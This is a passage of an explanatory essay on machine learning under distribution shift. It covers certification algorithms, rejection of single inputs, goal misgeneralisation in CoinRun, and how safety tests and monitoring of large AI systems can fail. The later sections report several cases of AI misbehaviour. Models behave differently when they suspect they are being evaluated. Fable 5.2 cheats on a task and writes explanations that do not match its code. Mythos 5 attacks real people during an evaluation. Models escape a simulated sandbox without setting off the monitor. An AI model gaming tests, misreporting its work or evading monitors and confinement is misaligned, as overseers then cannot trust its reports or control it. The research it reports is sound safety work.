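Their fastest algorithms require training inputs that lie in a ball of known radius and are hypercontractive, meaning that no polynomial of the inputs has rare values far beyond its typical size. The network's weights must be bounded. The new inputs can be anything, but their labels must be bounded. Otherwise, one label with a value of a million among a million new examples would add a million to the mean squared error, and the learner couldn't detect this from the inputs.

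The algorithm works in three steps:

1. It draws reference inputs from both distributions and turns each into a feature, a fixed function that measures how similar an input is to that reference input.
2. It fits a weighted sum of these features to the old labels.
3. It draws fresh inputs from both distributions and looks for a weighted sum of features whose mean square is noticeably larger on the new inputs than on the old. If there is one, it rejects. It also rejects if any new input lies outside the ball.

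The network with the lowest joint error is close to some unknown weighted sum of the features, so its difference from the fitted function is also close to a weighted sum. If no weighted sum grows on the new inputs, a difference that was small on the old inputs stays small. In linear regression, the same check would catch the shift that hurt ridge regression, where the new inputs vary strongly in directions where the training inputs hardly varied.

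For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, the running time is polynomial in d, 1/ε and the bound on the labels. For a single ReLU, it is still polynomial in d but is multiplied by 2^O(1/ε). The difference comes from the ReLU's corner, because the features stand in for polynomials, which are smooth and need a high degree to fit a corner closely. Between −1 and 1, a straight line comes within 0.005 of the sigmoid and a cubic within about 0.0001. Coming within 0.01 of the ReLU takes a polynomial of degree 14, and 0.001 takes degree 140.

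The polynomial's degree grows as log(1/ε) for the sigmoid and as 1/ε for the ReLU. Its coefficients can grow exponentially with the degree, and the running time depends on their size. At ε = 0.01, leaving out constants, this exponential factor is 100 for the sigmoid and about 10³⁰ for the ReLU. For a single ReLU, the algorithm therefore runs in polynomial time only for errors down to about 1/log d, where d is the number of coordinates, or roughly 0.1 when d is 1,000. The best known algorithms for ordinary learning with arbitrary label noise take about as long, so the long running time is not due to the change of distribution.

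The sigmoid algorithm is impractical even though it runs in polynomial time. Even with every constant in the proof set to 1, an ε of 0.1 in the final guarantee would require more than 10²⁰ fresh inputs from each distribution. If the training inputs have bell-curve tails instead of a bounded range, the running time also grows exponentially with the number of hidden units.

Suppose the labels lie between −1 and 1 and the best network has an error of opt = 0.05 on old inputs. Another network has an error of 0.06 on old inputs and 0.08 on new ones, so λ is at most 0.14. With ε = 0.02, if the learner accepts, its error on new inputs is guaranteed to be at most 0.05 + 0.14 + 0.02 = 0.21. The mean squared error is then at most 0.044, so at most 18% of the new predictions are off by more than 0.5.

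Suppose instead that the labelling rule is different for the new inputs and the lowest joint error is 0.72. The guarantee weakens to 0.79, which is hardly useful, because always outputting zero has an error of at most 1. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so it accepts equally often. It can report estimates of opt and ε but not of λ, so it cannot report an estimate of the total.

### Rejecting single inputs

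A few strange inputs can make a learner reject a whole set of new inputs, most of which it could have labelled correctly. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) instead lets the classifier abstain on individual inputs. The classifier may reject at most a share ε of old inputs, and may accept and mislabel at most a share ε of new ones. This guarantee holds for any type of classifier with a finite VC dimension and any new inputs, even if an adversary chooses them. The guarantee doesn't limit the share of new inputs rejected, so the classifier might accept only 2% of them. If ε is 1%, half of those accepted could be mislabelled.

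The learner needs to see the new inputs before deciding which to reject. Suppose the rule labels some unknown interval +1 and everything else −1, and all 10,000 training inputs, drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 1, have the label −1. The interval could lie in any gap between training inputs, so a learner that rejected every doubtful input would reject nearly everything. But no gap is likely to contain much more than 0.1% of the old distribution, so always answering −1 would rarely be wrong on inputs from that distribution. If 30% of the new inputs fall in a single gap, one interval could make all of those answers wrong, so the learner rejects the inputs in that gap.

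The method of Goldwasser and colleagues has to find the candidate classifier with the fewest training errors, which can take too long even for simple types of classifier. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (May 2026) instead presents a method that discards suspicious new inputs in rounds and assumes that the training inputs are well behaved.

Rejecting single inputs is at least as hard as rejecting whole sets, because a learner that rejects single inputs can be converted into one that rejects a whole set whenever clearly more than a share ε of the new inputs are rejected. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, May 2026) proved that the reverse conversion is also possible for learners that must work for every training distribution.

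The proof uses the whole-set learner as a detector. If the learner accepts, its classifier can label every new input. If it rejects a set of m new inputs, it has distinguished them from m old ones. When the old inputs are replaced by new ones one at a time, at least one replacement must change the chance of rejection by about 1/m or more, which gives a weak test for whether a single input is old or new. The algorithm uses such tests to split the input space into regions and runs the learner again in each. It ends with regions where the learner accepts, regions that contain almost only new inputs, and regions that contain almost only old ones. It rejects inputs in the regions with almost only new inputs. In the regions with almost only old inputs, it can give any label, since new inputs rarely fall there.

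The equivalence implies that, without assumptions about the training inputs, certifying a perceptron is at least as hard as learning DNF formulas, which join groups of "and" conditions with "or". Learning these formulas efficiently is a long-standing open problem. An efficient test therefore probably has to assume that the training inputs are standard normal, or something similar.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues also found a way around this by letting the learner request labels for inputs of its choice before it receives the new inputs. It can then estimate the teacher's weights to within γ/3. For inputs of length 1, the estimated w·x is off by at most γ/3, so its sign is certain to be right whenever the estimate is at least 2γ/3 in absolute value. The learner accepts these inputs, changes coordinates so that many of the remaining training inputs lie farther from the boundary, and repeats.

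### Replacing the joint-error benchmark

The guarantee opt + λ + ε is wasteful even when nothing changes. If old and new examples have the same distribution, λ is twice opt, so the guarantee is 3·opt + ε, while ordinary learning can reach opt + ε. In November 2026, Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proposed a different target for classifiers. The shift multiaccuracy error of a classifier h is

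the maximum over candidates f of [P_new(h ≠ f) − (error of f on old inputs)]

When the shift multiaccuracy error is small, h disagrees with each candidate on new inputs at most slightly more often than that candidate errs on old ones. Both rates can be estimated without labels for the new inputs. On new inputs, h's error is at most the error of f*, the candidate with the lowest joint error, plus the rate at which h and f* disagree. That rate is at most f*'s error on old inputs plus the shift multiaccuracy error, so h's error is at most λ plus the shift multiaccuracy error, with no separate opt term. If the best candidate errs on 5% of inputs and the distribution has not changed, the guarantee improves from 15% + ε to 10% + ε.

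Under this target, a learner has to reject when candidates that fit the old data disagree too much on the new inputs. Suppose two candidates make no errors on old inputs but disagree on 30% of the new ones. Any h must disagree with at least one of them on at least 15% of the new inputs, so its shift multiaccuracy error is at least 15%. This happens with large ReLU networks, which can fit every example and still differ by any amount beyond the range of their data.

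Stavropoulos shows that known algorithms can be adapted to the new target, though the classifier may have to choose some answers at random. For perceptrons with standard normal training inputs, a broad class of algorithms that rely on noisy averages needs time d^Ω(1/ε), while the known method takes d^Õ(1/ε²). The bound on new errors still includes the joint error, which nobody can estimate without new labels.

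### What the tests miss

Completeness guarantees acceptance only when old and new inputs have the same distribution, so a learner may reject a harmless shift. For example, if the new inputs to the perceptron with 1,000 coordinates and β = 0.0002 vary a tenth as much in the direction of ŵ as the old ones, about 5% of them fall in the disagreement region. The learner therefore rejects, although its true error is about 0.06%. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan describe a more tolerant test for perceptrons without a bias, which accepts a broad family of bell-shaped distributions but needs on the order of d⁴/ε² new inputs.

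All of these methods except the one that requests labels also need a sample from the new distribution before they can guarantee anything about it, and that sample can be much larger than the one needed for learning. *Relatively Smart* (Dughmi and Pour, 2026) gives an extreme example with n possible inputs, all but √n of which have the same label. If all inputs are equally likely, a learner that sees one labelled example and always repeats its label has an expected error of about 2/√n, or 0.2% when n is a million. Certifying an error about that low takes about √n unlabelled inputs, or a thousand, because the inputs with the rarer label might be far more common than assumed.

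A few labelled examples from the new distribution can reveal a change in the labelling rule, which no number of unlabelled inputs can do. If a fixed classifier makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen new examples, its error on the new distribution is below 1% with 95% confidence, regardless of its size or the number of input coordinates. New labels can also help in training. Ben-David and colleagues minimise a weighted average of the errors on new and old examples, with weights α and 1 − α. This average differs from the error on new inputs by at most (1 − α)(D + λ), so setting α to 0.8 limits the effect of the shift to a fifth of D + λ. However, it also increases random error, because most of the weight then rests on a small number of labelled examples.

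## Do results on small networks say when a large AI system can be trusted?

A large language model has billions of weights and trains on far more varied data than any network described so far. Few of the numbers worked out for small networks apply to it, but several of the arguments do, because they don't depend on the size of the network.

One of these arguments is that if two rules agree on every training example, the examples cannot distinguish them, so the network's behaviour on inputs the training data do not cover depends on its implicit bias. Adding weights does not help, since a larger network can usually represent everything a smaller one can, including the wrong rules. The limits on certificates also apply to large networks, because unlabelled inputs cannot reveal a change in the correct labels. However, a few hundred labelled examples from a new source are enough to check a fixed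 system of any size on that source.

The training thresholds found for small networks do not apply to large AI systems. A perceptron needs 62 examples per weight to reach 1% error, but this figure assumes normally distributed inputs and a true rule that is itself a perceptron. It therefore doesn't show that a model with a billion weights would need 62 billion examples. Thresholds differed even between similar small networks. The share of the modular addition table that Nanda's transformers needed depended on the modulus, p.

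Implicit biases are harder to classify. Some transformers tended to learn the lowest-degree rule, but using a different kind of attention or adding an input value changed that. Experiments on small networks can suggest which biases to look for in a large model, but only tests on the large model can confirm them.

### What broader data can change

In the parabola example, every additional training point came from the same interval. A model trained on much of the web also gets examples from new regions, so many inputs that would require a small network to extrapolate are within the range covered by the large model's training data. For example, a big enough photograph collection probably includes camels on grass.

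Large models may also have better features. The networks that predicted motion under gravity extrapolated better once researchers gave them the right combination of mass and distance, and a large model might already have learned such a combination from another task. In single-index models, too, earlier training that narrows down the relevant direction reduces the number of examples needed.

Outsiders can't easily measure how much these two advantages matter, because developers seldom publish their full training data. Without that data, a correct answer to an unusual question could come from extrapolation or from something similar in the training set.

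More varied data also may not separate two features that always occur together. In a well-known video game experiment, a network could handle endless new levels but had still learned the wrong rule.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun to measure how well trained agents handle new levels. A character starts at the far left and must reach a coin at the far right without touching obstacles. A program generates an unlimited supply of levels. With enough levels and training time, agents learned to play almost perfectly on all levels of this kind.

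Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested what such an agent does when the coin is somewhere else. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. The network received the screen's pixels and chose the character's moves. It earned a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and no reward for anything else. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, in training, but at a random place that the character could reach in the test levels.

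The agent still avoided obstacles in the test levels, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. During training, going to the coin and going to the right had earned the same reward. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one that training rewarded.

Their formal definition requires that the agent earn little reward in the new setting and that its behaviour be more probable for a policy that pursues some goal than for one that pursues none. They calculated these probabilities in a small grid world. The probability of being goal-directed was above 99.9% for a policy that walked to the goal's old position, and 7% for one that had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes intractable for large systems.

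Two parts of the trained CoinRun system had learned different rules. The critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The actor, which chooses the moves, simply went right. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the actor went through it all 114 times it reached it, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

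They also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some training levels. Randomising just 2% of the levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and larger shares reduced it further. For comparison, they measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin by accident.

Linear regression shows why such a small share can matter. Let x₁ be the position of the coin and x₂ the position of the end of the level, both measured from their averages and with equal variance. If x₁ = x₂ in every example, only the sum of the two weights affects the fit, and gradient descent from zero divides that sum equally between them, however many examples there are. If x₁ and x₂ instead vary independently in 2% of the examples, the data determine both weights. Gradient descent can then learn the difference between the weights, though 99 times more slowly than their sum, because the inputs have 99 times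 as much variance in the direction where x₁ and x₂ change together as in the direction where they change oppositely.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and tried another remedy, placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level. The agent extrapolated correctly, learning to collect coins in the rest of the level too, where it had never seen them. Running to the end was a poor strategy in training, which favoured a rule that also worked elsewhere.

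The amount of variation needed differs between tasks, though. In another game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

A later experiment shows how easily a test score can hide that an agent learned the wrong rule. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end and then moved the coin. The trained agent did not seek out the coin but still collected it in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, and the small difference may just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

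### Safety tests are also a sample

Developers test a model before release to predict how it will behave in use. The tests and real use come from different distributions, as the CoinRun levels did. A model that can recognise tests could behave well only during them, and its test results would match those of a model that always behaves well.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make these models easy to oversee are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the findings, in 96% of the runs in one test a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

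Suppose a model passes all 1,000 tests it is given but suspects it is being tested in 960 of them. If suspicion does not affect its behaviour, its failure rate under test conditions is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. If suspicion does affect its behaviour, only the other 40 tests show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and its failure rate there could be as high as 7%. The model may also suspect tests during ordinary use, so suspecting 96% of tests does not by itself show how well it can tell them from ordinary use.

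Some evidence suggests that AI systems behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same statement reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative, and they come from a single environment chosen because it seemed likely to be revealing.

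Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in actual use. The tests involved long tasks in which an agent met a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for those that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose or a false one shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions.

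These two studies suggest that no single correction can turn test results into a forecast of behaviour in use. In an automated audit of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, a judge found signs in 43% of the transcripts that awareness of being tested had shaped one of the model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) similarly objects that Anthropic's report gives little indication of how much behaviour changed, or in which direction.

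A model can also mistake reality for a test. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. In its reasoning, the model often concluded, without valid grounds, that the targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said this would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

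### Monitoring after release

Tests before release cannot cover everything, so developers also monitor systems in use. Monitoring can change how a system behaves. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that agents wrote much less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

The same article describes an AISI experiment in which models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment meant to confine them, while a monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude refusals, which made up 64% of Mythos 5.2's runs. The model's safeguards were off. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complex actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these findings,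 states that some properties that monitoring depends on are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

Keeping a guarantee up to date is hard even for simpler systems. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) studies gates that pass on a model's answer only if a confidence score is high enough. It uses labelled examples to certify a gate's precision, the share of passed answers that are correct. If the true precision is 95%, an 80% chance of certifying that it is at least 90% requires 179 passed examples. Certifying 50 groups of users or tasks at once requires 450 per group, or 13,407 per group if the true precision is only 91%.

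Certification can therefore rule out most of a system's actions. When a language model with 14 billion weights chose which software tools to call, a gate could pass 79% of the model's calls at a precision target of 80%, but only 17% at a target of 90%.

These certificates hold only for the distribution that supplied the labelled examples. Priye and colleagues tested what happens when that distribution changes, using a classifier that sorts requests by what the user wants. When they raised the share of requests outside the classifier's scope to 30%, the old gate's precision fell to 75.3%. They also simulated a change in which answers are correct by turning some of the classifier's confident correct answers into errors while leaving the requests unchanged.

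| Change | Response | Precision | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweight old examples, true shares known | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweight old examples, shares estimated | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Correct answers change, 5% severity | Recalibrate with new labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| Correct answers change, 10% severity | Recalibrate with new labels | No certificate | 0% |

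Reweighting gives more influence to old examples that resemble the new requests. It cannot help when only the correct answers change, so the gate then needs new labels. A monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic detected such changes slowly. At a severity of 2.5%, its detection rate within 2,000 probes was only 11.3%.

Small changes in error rate are hard to detect from a few labels. If a system's error rate rises from 5% to 7.5%, a sample of 100 answers contains 7.5 errors on average instead of 5, but chance alone typically moves the count by about two. If 5% of answers are labelled, collecting 100 labels takes 2,000 answers, and the system makes about 50 extra errors in that time.

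### Answers that can be checked

If people can check an answer directly, they do not need to know whether the question resembled the training data. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

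Nobody had proved the hypothesis before, so Claude could not have copied the proof from its training data. This is evidence that large models can go far beyond known answers, but the reason to believe the theorem is that Lean checked the proof. The check would be just as convincing if the proof had come from a model with a long record of errors. People have to trust only Lean's checker and the translation of the hypothesis into Lean, and they can examine both without knowing anything about Claude's training.

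A program that passes tests on lists of up to 40 items may still fail on a list of 100, just as Zhou's transformers often failed on longer additions. A formal proof can cover inputs of every length, but only for the properties somebody has written down.

A model's description of its own work is no substitute for checking the work. When a grader marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, peralice at first suspected errors in the grader, because the model's explanations looked honest. But the code turned out to use different numbers from those in the explanations.

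Many decisions have to be made before anyone can fully check the system's answer. A doctor may learn only months later whether a diagnosis was right, and a company may not know whether a plan works until it has carried it out. In such cases, people still have to judge whether to trust the system by how similar the new situation is to those in which it has proved reliable.
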